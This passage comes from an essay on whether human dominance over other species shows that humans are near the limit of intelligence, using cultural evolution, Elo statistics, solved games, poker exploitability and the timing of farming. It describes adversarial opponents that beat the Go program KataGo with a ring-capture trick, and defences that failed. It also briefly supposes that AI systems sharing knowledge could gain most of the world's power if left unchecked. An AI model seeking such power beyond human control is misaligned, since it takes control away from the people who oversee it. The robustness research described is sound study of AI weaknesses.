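Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the historical evidence for it. They point out that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the link with population size disappears in simulations where learners copy a parent. The only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up is the bone point, which was simple to make. Afterwards they still built seaworthy bark canoes and wove baskets, which are harder to make. Of eight studies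 that weighed population size against other explanations for the complexity of tools and culture, six found that population size had no effect. Defenders of the model cite other research that links larger populations to faster innovation.

Other supposed losses have been questioned. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but Henrich noted a suggestion that the earlier bones came from seals' stomachs. The archaeologist Rhys Jones claimed in 1977 that Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire, but Taylor, in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, found that Jones had no archaeological evidence for this. McShane (2025), in *A triumph of human resilience*, reviews a history by Shayne Breen that describes skilled land management and a complex religious life rather than isolation and decline. Tasmania therefore adds little support to the cultural explanation, but that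 explanation doesn't depend on Tasmania. The Polar Inuit case shows that people can lose useful knowledge and fail to recover it, whatever the effect of population size.

### The timeline of human power

People with recognizably modern anatomy have existed for some 300,000 years. They have farmed for about 12,000 of those years, lived in cities for about 9,000 and written for about 5,000. Industry is about 250 years old, less than 0.1 per cent of the whole period. Most of what people now cite as human control over nature dates from those 250 years.

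The human brain changed over the past 300,000 years, but at the wrong time to explain the rise of farming and industry. The early *Homo sapiens* from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco had modern faces but long, low braincases, according to *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*. The rounder modern shape came later. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* places fossils from the Late Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago, within the modern range. Modern skulls were therefore in place around the time farming began, and brains have become slightly smaller since. Skull size and shape can't rule out subtler genetic changes over the past 12,000 years, but industry has existed for only about ten generations, which is very little time for natural selection to act.

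People alive today provide further evidence. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* explains that differences between modern societies' tools don't indicate differences in cognitive capacity. The tools differ because of such things as the local food supply, available materials, how often people move, and what earlier generations passed down.

David Chapman goes further in *Better without AI*, which a reader quoted in reply to the LessWrong post, and says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That is probably too strong. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed, and no other ape has spread across such a wide range of habitats. But they relied on tailored clothing and accumulated local knowledge to do it, so this early success was also partly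 due to culture.

### Language as a one-time step

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, turned the cultural explanation into a hypothesis about how intelligent humans are. In *How Smart Are Humans?*, which he labels free speculation, he supposes that only humans have an innate ability to use complex language, as the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks, and that humans are also somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps one and a half times as intelligent. Language lets people exchange complex ideas and build on them over generations, so these two differences together could account for everything humans have done that apes have not.

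Skalse argues that a species can gain language only once. If most of the difference between humans and apes came from acquiring it, a further increase in intelligence might not bring a comparable gain. He concludes that AI might reach the level of human geniuses and go well beyond it, but not to an incomprehensible extent. He also suggests that orangutans with language, but otherwise no cleverer than they are now, might eventually outcompete humans without it. Nobody can test this, but it illustrates why a spacecraft is poor evidence of how clever its builders are, since humans without language could not have built one either.

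Skalse first supported the idea by citing "feral" children who had grown up among animals and did not seem much better than animals at solving problems. Others in the discussion replied that such stories are badly documented. The better-documented cases involve severe neglect, and some of those children may have had developmental disabilities from birth.

The best-known case of language deprivation is Genie, an American girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language. Skalse cites an estimate that at 14 she had a mental age of between five and eight. Some researchers guessed that she had been born with average intelligence. But Genie had also suffered severe abuse and had little stimulation of any kind, so nobody can separate the effects of missing language from the effects of the abuse and neglect. Skalse accepts this, and says that his argument depends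 only on the weaker claim that language gives a species a large advantage.

### Whether the capacity for culture is itself intelligence

*Limits to Learning*, another forum essay, presents a more extreme version of the cultural view. It argues that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none", and that nearly everything clever a person does is imitation. It gives the example of counting, which children learn so early that it seems innate, though hardly anyone would invent a system for counting to a hundred. Educated Romans did arithmetic with clumsy numerals for centuries without inventing the Hindu-Arabic digits that schoolchildren now use.

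These examples show that inventing is much harder than learning, but not that chimpanzees learn as well as humans. A child can learn to count to a hundred and later learn calculus, while no chimpanzee has done either, even with human teachers. One critic of Skalse asked whether a monkey with perfect communication, but no other improvement, could learn calculus. If it couldn't, then humans differ from monkeys in understanding as well as communication. Communication is also something brains do, so it is odd to exclude it from intelligence when comparing species.

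Boyd, Richerson and Henrich are more moderate than the essay. They think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but that this isn't enough to explain human success. A weaker form of premise 2 therefore still holds. Humans dominate partly because of a cognitive ability, which includes learning from each other unusually well, but that ability needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to produce anything like the control humans have today.

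Another reply to Skalse is that sharing knowledge did give humans their advantage, but that such a gain could happen more than once. Speech is slow and people often misunderstand each other. An expert may spend years training a student and still not pass everything on. Copying a digital mind avoids that loss, and two such minds might even merge what they had learned. If the human advantage came from a crude way of sharing knowledge, a much better way might bring another large advantage, even if no single mind became much cleverer. Skalse agreed that such machines would probably end up with most of the power on earth if left unchecked, but thought people could control them more easily if their advantage came from sharing and speed.

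According to the LessWrong post, better sharing probably wouldn't matter as much as first becoming able to accumulate more than a little knowledge. One reader argued that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, so the only difference left is speed. But the timeline suggests that speed matters a great deal. Foragers 20,000 years ago already accumulated knowledge, yet modern engineers have far more control over the world because knowledge has since accumulated faster and for longer, without any further step in the brain.

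### What dominance can measure

If human dominance comes mostly from culture, it is a poor measure of individual intelligence. That weakens the argument that humans are near-optimal, but it also weakens a common argument for expecting far greater minds, which extrapolates from the gap in power between chimpanzees and humans. A modest difference in individual ability, followed by a long accumulation of culture, could have produced that whole gap, so the gap doesn't show that the next modest improvement in brains would produce another as large.

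Premise 3 is more plausible as a claim about civilizations, since control over the world seems to increase with accumulated knowledge. But that knowledge is still growing, so on this reading human dominance is not evidence that control has reached its limit.

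## Why beating weaker rivals does not show closeness to the best possible

According to premise 4, dominance as complete as that of humans leaves little room for greater ability. The fire ant campaign showed that human dominance has gaps, but the premise would fail even without them. If humans won every conflict with every other species, that would show that humans are more capable than those species, but not how much more capable than humans something could be.

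A win gives a lower bound on the winner's skill. Showing that the winner is close to the best possible also requires an upper bound, meaning a reason to think that no possible player could do much better. Wins over weak rivals can't provide one, because a player close to the best possible and a player far below it can both have a perfect record against opponents who are weak enough. For example, an Olympic sprinter and an unfit adult can both win every race against toddlers.

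### What a thousand straight wins can show

The Elo scale puts numbers on this. Its odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 for a player d points ahead amount to an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If we ignore draws, E is the chance of winning a game. Suppose a player has won 1,000 games in a row against the same opponent and nobody knows the size of the lead. For each possible lead, the chance of such a run is E to the power of 1,000.

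| Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning 1,000 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.909 | practically zero |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.00005 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.99999 | 0.99 |
| 4,000 | 0.9999999999 | 0.9999999 |

The run of 1,000 wins is strong evidence against a small lead, since a player 800 points ahead would achieve it only about once in 20,000 attempts. But it barely distinguishes a lead of 2,000 points from a lead of 4,000, because either would almost certainly produce 1,000 wins. By Bayes' theorem, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, which here is 1 to 0.99 in favour of the larger lead. If these two leads were the only possibilities and equally likely at the start, the probability of the larger one should rise from 50 to 50.25 per cent.

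Winning more games raises the lower bound on the lead only slowly. With a lead of d points, the chance of n straight wins is close to exp(−n × 10^(−d/400)), which equals 0.37 when d is 400 × log₁₀ n. Each tenfold increase in the number of wins therefore raises the lower bound by 400 points. If 1,000 straight wins cast a certain amount of doubt on a lead of only 1,200 points, it would take about 100,000 to cast as much doubt on a lead of only 2,000, and about 10 billion for a lead of only 4,000.

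A record with occasional losses would be more informative than an unbroken run of wins, because it would put an upper limit on the stronger player's lead as well as a lower one. A player who scores 75 per cent against a rival over many games, for example, is about 191 Elo points ahead. But the record limits only the gap between those two players. The Elo formula has no term for the best possible play, so someone exactly 2,000 points ahead of a rival could be 50 or 5,000 points below the best possible player.

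### Checkers and chess endings, where perfect play is available for comparison

Researchers have worked out the result of perfect play for a few games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The team computed the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the important lines of play reached those positions.

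Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, dominated checkers from the 1950s to the 1990s, losing fewer than ten games. He also seems to have been close to perfect. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws, and in 1994 they drew six games before illness forced him to withdraw.

In checkers, a dominant player was close to the best possible. The evidence for this is the proof that perfect play leads to a draw, together with his results against a program that played many endings perfectly. His decades of wins over other people could not have shown it, because they would have looked the same in a game with far more room for improvement.

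Chess is too large to solve in this way, but computers have solved its endings by working backwards from checkmate. A program lists every checkmate with a given set of pieces, then marks the positions from which one move reaches a checkmate, then the positions where every move leads to one of those. It repeats the last two steps until it has no more positions to mark. The resulting tables now cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can compare a grandmaster's moves in those positions with perfect play.

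Grandmasters make mistakes even in endings with very few pieces. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson had a table of perfect play for king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treated as a fairly routine win for the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against the table's defence and failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allow. After studying the ending he tried again and won with no moves to spare, although perfect play needs at most 31. Strong players had long been winning this ending, but against defenders who also made mistakes.

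A whole community of experts can share an error and still beat everyone else, as generations of chess masters did. From 1851, chess books described a defensive position in which a lone knight could supposedly hold out against two bishops. In 1983, Thompson's tables showed that the bishops win, although it can take them 66 moves.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Nobody has solved Go on the full board, so professionals had to guess how far they were from perfect play. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Before there were strong programs, Go players had a saying that a top professional would need three stones to play against God.

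In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game defied centuries of conventional wisdom and opened up new strategies for human players. A year later a successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil. Until shortly before these matches, professionals had beaten every program they met in even games. Nobody could have inferred from that record that a player could exist who would beat them, or that another could beat that player every time.

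The professionals' estimate of three stones may still have been roughly right. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. He lost the first game and won the next two. Lantz describes the handicap in *go lives* as roughly equal to one extra move at the start. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026) puts it at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

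The result surprised many people. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals given the same handicap, and observers had thought even one win would be a success for Shin. Lee Sedol told the Korea JoongAng Daily, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, that he lost to programs even with two stones, and barely won a game in which he had unlimited time and the program had 20 seconds a move.

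Three games under those time limits suggest that the best human is roughly two stones weaker than KataGo. A perfect player would be at least as strong as KataGo and could use any amount of time, so two stones is closer to a minimum for the gap between the best human and perfect play than to an estimate of it. A seventeen-point advantage is enough to decide nearly every even game between experts, even though it is a small part of a board with 361 intersections.

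### Poker programs that won competitions and lost to a simple attack

Exploitability is a good measure of how far a strategy is from perfect play. It is the average amount the strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players alternate seats, perfect play has an exploitability of zero because no opponent can beat it on average.

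Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, applied this test to programs that play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet any number of their chips. Until then, researchers had ranked such programs mostly by playing them against each other. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three in their matches. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.)

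Lisý and Bowling built a simple attacker that is given the program's strategy but not its cards. The attacker assigns a probability to each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands and updates these probabilities after each of the program's actions. It then looks one action ahead and picks the bet that would pay best if nobody bet again. Because the attacker plays legal poker, it can't win more than the best possible opponent would, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

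| Strategy | Loss per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|
| Folding every hand | 750 |
| Act1, third in 2016 | at least 3,302 |
| Slumbot, second in 2016 | at least 4,020 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | at least 4,789 |
| Hyperborean 2013 | at least 5,062 |

A player who always folds loses a whole big blind in one seat and half of one in the other, or an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand. Against the opponent best suited to beat it, each of the four programs lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. These losses are more than a hundred times the margins that decided the competition.

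Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as if they were the same, which the programs did because they could not handle all the possible cards. Their rivals in the competition did the same, and none was built to exploit it.

Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition but was less exploitable, so competition results and exploitability can rank players differently. Lisý and Bowling did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because its strategy had been simplified to fit the competition's disk space limit.

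Exploitability measures how close a program is to perfect play. By that measure, the leading programs were far from perfect even while they beat nearly all their opponents. A highly exploitable program can still be strong against ordinary opponents, because they can't read its strategy and calculate the odds of every hand.

More recent work has also found that a program's results against other opponents do not show how well it will do against one trained to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that closely matched programs for a digital card game were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a new opponent against each of the highest-rated agents from several training methods. One agent lost to its new opponent more than 90 per cent of the time, whichever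 side it played.

In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved fixed-limit hold'em, a smaller version of the game, after more than 900 years of processor time spread over many machines. The game was small enough for the program's makers to calculate the best possible reply to Cepheus's play and confirm that it gained almost nothing. This upper bound on what any opponent could gain showed that Cepheus was close to optimal, without any need for results against actual opponents.

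### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Go lacks the hidden cards that might make poker a special case, and KataGo has played it above human level for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues nevertheless trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The opponent learned by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It does not play Go well. Its main trick is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

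Amateurs can easily beat the opponent that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats the amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because ratings put all players in a single order. The Elo calculation above therefore favored premise 4 by assuming that someone who reliably beats one player will also beat everyone weaker than that player, which can be false.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting to train it on examples of the trick. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. After the extra training, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But training the attacker further raised its win rate to 92 per cent, using only 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence had taken. Another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions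 per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play.

A second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at the highest search setting. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker, which won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. So the defence helped, at least against attackers with little computing power.

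The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old design caused the blind spot. The new program reached the level of top professionals but lost 78 per cent of games to a version of the same attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the blind spot, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both copies evaluate wrongly.

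The final version of their study, published in 2025, still found no defence that withstood newly trained attackers. KataGo's own training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and its developers report that the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They do not mention the ring attack in their announcements. A transformer had the same weakness in the earlier tests, so greater strength in ordinary games is no reason to assume the weakness has gone.

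People handle the ring positions easily, so in that respect they are more robust than the programs. But researchers found KataGo's blind spot by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of it, and nobody can do that with a human champion. Any blind spots that all people share may never come up in contests between people or with ants.

### Errors that an observer can and cannot see

Strong play can look perfect to a weaker observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if the agent never makes an error that the observer can systematically predict. An agent that is efficient in choosing actions always does at least as well by its own goals as it would with the best strategy the observer can think of.

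Prices in a busy stock market are the standard comparison. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction. Similarly, an ordinary chess player should treat a modern program as efficient. If one of its moves looks bad, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Arbital does not extend this to all humans, since a grandmaster with hours to think might still find an improvement.

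Efficiency is a much weaker property than optimality. An agent is efficient if no strategy the observer can imagine would do better, but it is optimal only if no better strategy exists. Today's chess programs and a perfect player would look equally faultless to a beginner, even though the perfect player might regularly beat the programs.

Human dominance over ants is at most evidence that humans are more efficient than ants. No ant could propose a better way for people to build a house, but ants couldn't have proposed one to the builders of the first mud huts either, and those builders had a great deal of room to improve.

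Humans may seem near-optimal partly because humans are the ones judging. People can't point to strategies that no one can think of, so the best human plans tend to look close to the best possible. Planners at any level of ability would tend to see their own best plans the same way.

Humans do worse than this when they act in organizations. Arbital notes that a company's share price often jumps when the company reverses a mistake that many investors had recognized for years. Such a company was not efficient even relative to ordinary human observers. The late start on the screwworm fly plants was a similar lapse.

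An agent can also dominate without being efficient. The Go program KataGo can dominate professionals and still make blunders that an amateur would avoid in positions where stones form a ring. If human dominance over other species is similar, humans may be making large errors that no other species has been able to exploit.

### The opposite inference, from ants to minds far above humans

The opposite argument starts from the same gap between humans and other animals. Skalse presents this argument in *How Smart Are Humans?* before questioning it. According to the argument, the gap means that the range of possible intelligence is very wide. It would be surprising if humans were at the top of such a range, so much greater intelligence is probably possible.

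The large gap between ants and humans does show that the range of ability is at least that wide. Concluding that there is also much room above humans requires an assumption about where humans are likely to be in that range. Suppose that a scale of ability runs from ants to the best possible, and that humans are equally likely to be at any point on it. Then they have a one in ten chance of being in the top tenth, and an even chance of being at least as far from the best possible as they are from ants.

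Those figures come almost entirely from the assumption that every position is equally likely. The comparison with ants only sets the unit of length. The figures also depend on the choice of scale, because a distribution that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on its logarithm.

We cannot infer how close a champion is to perfect play just from how easily they beat beginners. In both checkers and Go, a beginner has almost no chance against a champion. But Tinsley turned out to play checkers almost perfectly, while in Go, AlphaGo surpassed Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo.

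Still, the opposite inference is stronger than premise 4. It correctly rules out the idea that all minds must be roughly alike in power. It also makes a ceiling exactly at the human level look like a coincidence that needs an explanation, such as a limit on what evolution can build. But it can't show how much room there is above that level, especially if much of the gap between humans and other species came from language and accumulated knowledge.

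One reader offered slow progress in human research as more direct evidence of that room. For example, researchers described the advantages of a very simple component of neural networks in 2000, and the field then ignored it for about a decade. The reader called human performance in such work abysmal. Skalse asked what the reader was comparing it to. People certainly miss much of what is in the data, but no practical computer can find the simplest explanation for a large body of data. Any mind has to use rough methods for most of what it sees, so even a mind as capable as computation allows would often miss things that look obvious afterwards.

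Skalse's reply weakens any attempt to measure the room for improvement over human performance by listing human mistakes. A mistake counts only if some feasible method would have avoided it without making more mistakes elsewhere. This is hard to show in general, although in chess endings we can use tablebases to show it position by position.

### What would indicate a nearby ceiling

The games with known answers suggest one better sign of near-perfect play, which is that extra effort stops helping. KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of its speed is worth about 150 to 250 Elo points. By the Elo formula, a copy running twice as fast would score about 70 to 81 per cent against the original. A nearly perfect player could not gain that much from thinking twice as long, so KataGo is probably well below perfect play, and the best humans are further below it.

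When returns do shrink, the cause may be the method rather than the game. If KataGo's older networks had stopped improving, someone might have concluded that they had reached the limit of Go, but the transformers then turned out to be stronger. Similarly, any human skill that has levelled off may have reached the limit of a training method or of a human lifetime.

In games that allow draws, frequent draws among the strongest players are another sign of near-perfect play. Suppose a player could hold any opponent to a draw in half of their games. Even a perfect opponent would then score at most 0.75 per game, which corresponds to a rating lead of at most 191 points. Premise 4 lacks an upper bound of this kind. But the bound holds only if the player can draw that often against every possible opponent, and two players who share a blind spot can keep drawing with each other while both are far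 from perfect.

This sign is clearer in chess than in Go. The best chess programs nearly always draw from the normal starting position, so testers usually have them play each of a set of unbalanced openings twice, swapping sides. Even so, Stockfish, the leading chess program, gained up to 46 points between versions 17 and 18, and the new version won four times as many of these pairs of games as it lost. A 46-point lead means an expected score of about 57 per cent, and it is much smaller than the gain KataGo gets from a single doubling of speed.

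Play in Go on a 9x9 board may also be close to the best possible. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a collection of analysed openings that had grown by about 70 per cent since the previous version. The great majority of the lines rated as draws in the earlier version were still rated as draws after deeper analysis. Perfect play would produce this sort of stability, but the analysis is not a proof, because some other evaluations changed considerably.

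The most direct sign that a strategy is close to the best possible is that people search hard for a reply that beats it and fail to find one. How much this proves depends on how good the search was. Lisý and Bowling tested a strategy that calls every bet regardless of its cards. An attacker who may only call or fold wins nothing from it, so a search limited to those moves would rate one of the worst strategies in poker as perfect. The best reply is to wait until all the cards are on the table, then bet everything on the better half of hands. That bet wins three times out of four, so with stakes of 200 big blinds it gains ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200, or 50 big blinds per hand.

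Better poker programs can also look closer to unbeatable than they are. One large program used exact information about its cards but considered only a few bet sizes. When the attacker kept to those sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When it could choose from 56 sizes, but only in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 thousandths per hand.

Other species have not subjected human strategies to that kind of search, at least not by thinking. Ants can't study how people fight them and plan a response. Natural selection does something similar without thought, by testing enormous numbers of variants against whatever people use to kill them. It has already produced insects that survive insecticides and bacteria that survive antibiotics, which counter human strategies that once seemed to work every time.

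## Whether the first species to build a civilization would be barely able to

Humans may have only just enough ability to run a civilization, and may dominate other species because none of the others has one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of this account in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", rather than the smartest possible one. In his view, humans fill that niche because they got there first, not because they are especially well adapted to it.

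Dave Lindbergh made a similar argument online, in reply to someone who doubted that humans are far from the peak of intelligence. He compared humans to the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach with primitive lungs, and to the first dinosaur that used primitive wings to jump a little further than its rivals. Later animals were far better at living on land and flying. Human ancestors spent millions of years slightly less clever than people are now without building a civilization. Then, almost at once by evolutionary standards, the cleverest of them became able to build one and did. Lindbergh concluded that people are about as stupid as a species can be and still build a civilization.

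The essay *How minimal is our intelligence?*, which disputes this argument, attributes a further inference from it to the writer Gwern. People should find the problems of civilization hard, because if they could solve them easily, they would probably have been able to build one sooner. People do find them hard, but this is weak evidence for the argument, because a species with ability to spare would probably take on bigger projects until those became hard too.

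### The argument as a model

Suppose that the ability of a line of animals rises in small steps, and that a species can start a civilization once its ability passes some threshold. The step that crosses the threshold can't carry the species further past it than the size of that step, and on average carries it about half as far. If ability keeps rising at a rate v, and civilization begins only after a delay D, the species gains a further v × D in the meantime. Its overshoot, meaning its distance above the threshold when civilization begins, is therefore about

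half a step + v × D.

The rate of increase can be roughly estimated on a scale of ability where the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, about 7 million years ago, is at 0 and modern humans are at 100. If ability rose steadily over the whole period, it gained about 0.014 units every thousand years. If it only began to rise 2 million years ago, the gain was 0.05 units every thousand years. When the steps are this tiny, nearly all of a species' overshoot beyond the minimum ability needed for civilization comes from the delay between reaching that minimum and building one.

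| Delay between crossing the threshold and starting a civilization | Overshoot if ability rose for 7 million years | Overshoot if ability rose for 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 30,000 years | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 years | 1.4 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 years | 14 | 50 |

Bostrom's conclusion follows from this model only under several assumptions:

- Ability rises in small steps.
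- Ability is the last thing missing, so that a species with enough of it can start a civilization whatever its climate, body or numbers.
- Civilization begins soon after a species crosses the threshold.

If language arrived as a single step, as Skalse suggests, the assumption of small steps would be false. If language was worth, say, 40 units on this scale, the first species to acquire it could have been anywhere up to 40 units above the threshold. A slower process would fit the model better, and Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, think that the capacity for cumulative culture evolved over several hundred thousand years.

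### Why farming started so late

Cities depend on farming, so the start of farming is a reasonable test of the other assumptions. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger's *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) lists seven fairly well-understood places where people invented farming independently, and two less certain ones. People in the Near East began to domesticate wheat and barley about 11,600 years ago. People in Mexico were growing squash by about 10,000 years ago, and people in eastern North America began growing sunflowers and other local plants about 6,000 years ago. Each of the seven centres started with its own crops and, as far as archaeologists can tell, had no farming neighbours at the time.

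Anatomically modern humans appeared some 300,000 years ago, so all these inventions came in the last few per cent of that time. The separate populations on different continents probably inherited the necessary intelligence from common ancestors, since it would be a strange coincidence if each had evolved it within those few thousand years. One of the doubtful centres is New Guinea, which was joined to Australia when people arrived there at least 45,000 years ago. If New Guineans did invent farming, people probably had the ability to do so by then, more than 30,000 years before anyone farmed.

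Some researchers argue that the human brain became fully modern only about 40,000 years ago, which would shorten the delay. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* calls that date controversial and points out that, even if it is right, tens of thousands of years of very limited technical progress still followed.

Richerson and his co-authors blame the climate. Greenland ice cores show abrupt swings between warm and cold during the last ice age, some lasting only a decade or two. The sea temperature off California varied by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C since the ice age ended. The air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the present warm period, so plants grew more slowly. Even today, bad weather destroys roughly a tenth of a country's crops. If the swings were as severe in warmer regions as in Greenland, floods and droughts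 that now come once a century might have come once a decade, and farmers would have suffered crippling losses in most years.

People also needed time to develop farming. In the Near East, one of the quickest cases, they took about 4,000 years to go from ordinary foraging to farming villages. The ice-age climate changed much faster than that, so a community that had begun to specialize in one promising plant would soon have lost that plant.

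The history of the Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, is close to a natural experiment in how climate affects farming. During a warm spell from about 14,500 to 12,900 years ago, they settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned for about 1,300 years, they went back to a wandering life. Their successors began to domesticate the same plants when the warmth came back. Some archaeologists think instead that hunger during the cold spell drove the Natufians to plant their first crops. Richerson and colleagues reply that there had been about 15 similar swings earlier in the ice age, and none of them led to farming.

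A good climate was not enough by itself to bring about farming. Foragers in most of California and Australia had the same stable climate for more than 11,000 years, yet they never took up farming before Europeans arrived. This can be explained without any difference in intelligence, so it shows that people can be clever enough to farm and still not do it for thousands of years.

### Population and accumulated knowledge

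The archaeologist Mark Cohen proposed in 1977 that population growth pushed people into farming. In his account, human numbers rose slowly over tens of thousands of years until there was too little wild food to feed everyone.

Richerson's team object that populations grow much too fast for this. They use the standard logistic equation, in which a population N grows at a rate r when food is plentiful and stops growing when it reaches K, the number that the land can support:

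dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

If z₀ is the fraction of K that the population starts from, the time it takes to reach a fraction z is

t = (1/r) × ln[z(1 − z₀) / (z₀(1 − z))].

Suppose that 10,000 people start out in the Old World, which has about 100 million square kilometres of land, and that each square kilometre can feed one forager. With growth of 1 per cent a year, they reach 99 per cent of the maximum population in about 1,400 years. If an invention then doubles the food supply, they come just as close to the new maximum in only another 460 years. If crowding alone produced farmers, farming should have begun tens of thousands of years earlier than it did.

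Larger populations might also be able to preserve harder skills, as Henrich's model implies. Critics dispute that model, but if it is right, it too would explain the delay without assuming that humans lacked intelligence.

The archaeologist Robert Braidwood thought people had to learn enough about their local plants before they could farm. Foragers at Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee, were already gathering wild cereals and fruit during the ice age, so some of this learning began early. But if it started with the first people who behaved in a fully modern way, it led to almost no progress towards farming for 30,000 years. Then a few thousand years of stable climate were enough for farming to begin in several places at once. Knowledge probably determined how quickly people took up farming after the ice age, but it does not explain why so many started when they did.

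Of these explanations, climate fits the timing best, but all of them contradict the assumption that civilization followed soon after humans became clever enough for it.

### How far above the threshold that puts humans

In the model, a delay of 30,000 years adds only 0.4 to 1.5 units out of 100 to the overshoot. Humans would still be close to the minimum, even after being clever enough to farm for that long. The delay would put them well above it only if they had crossed the threshold at least several hundred thousand years ago.

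The previous warm period (about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago) is some evidence against such an early date. If people had been clever enough and only the ice was stopping them, they should have started farming then, but archaeologists have found no sign that they did. Richerson and his co-authors think that people of that time were very likely not capable of it, mentally or culturally. If so, the delay was no more than about 100,000 years, and the overshoot no more than about 5 units.

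The climate may have been the obstacle then too. Some records suggest that it was more variable than today's, while others indicate about 10,000 stable years, and carbon dioxide stayed high for twice that long. *How minimal is our intelligence?* argues instead that diet held people back until about 80,000 years ago, when a genetic change let them make a fatty acid the brain needs from a wider range of foods. On this account, only then could they stop depending on fish from African lakes and rivers and move into the Fertile Crescent, which had unusually good wild grains. But fossils from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel show that some people had reached the region before this change.

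The late start of farming shows that people did not build a civilization as soon as they could. Bostrom's looser claim can still hold if ability rose gradually and the previous warm period was good enough for farming. If ability came in a large jump, or if no earlier warm period was suitable, humans could have been far above the minimum ability needed for civilization when they began farming.

### Dolphins and octopuses

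The model also assumes that other species haven't built civilizations because they lack the intelligence. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an essay on why people see no alien civilizations, uses dolphins and octopuses to argue that a fair amount of intelligence evolves easily. Chimpanzees are poor evidence for this because they inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors they share with humans. The last ancestor that humans share with dolphins was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs. The last one they share with octopuses was probably less than a centimetre long, with a very simple nervous system. Dolphins and octopuses therefore evolved their intelligence largely independently.

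Neither dolphins nor octopuses have built anything like a civilization, and readers of the essay suggested reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Dolphins live in groups but have no limbs for handling objects, so they could hardly make complicated tools. Octopuses can handle objects well, but most live alone and die soon after breeding, so parents can't teach their young. Both also live under water, where they can't light fires to bake pots or smelt metal.

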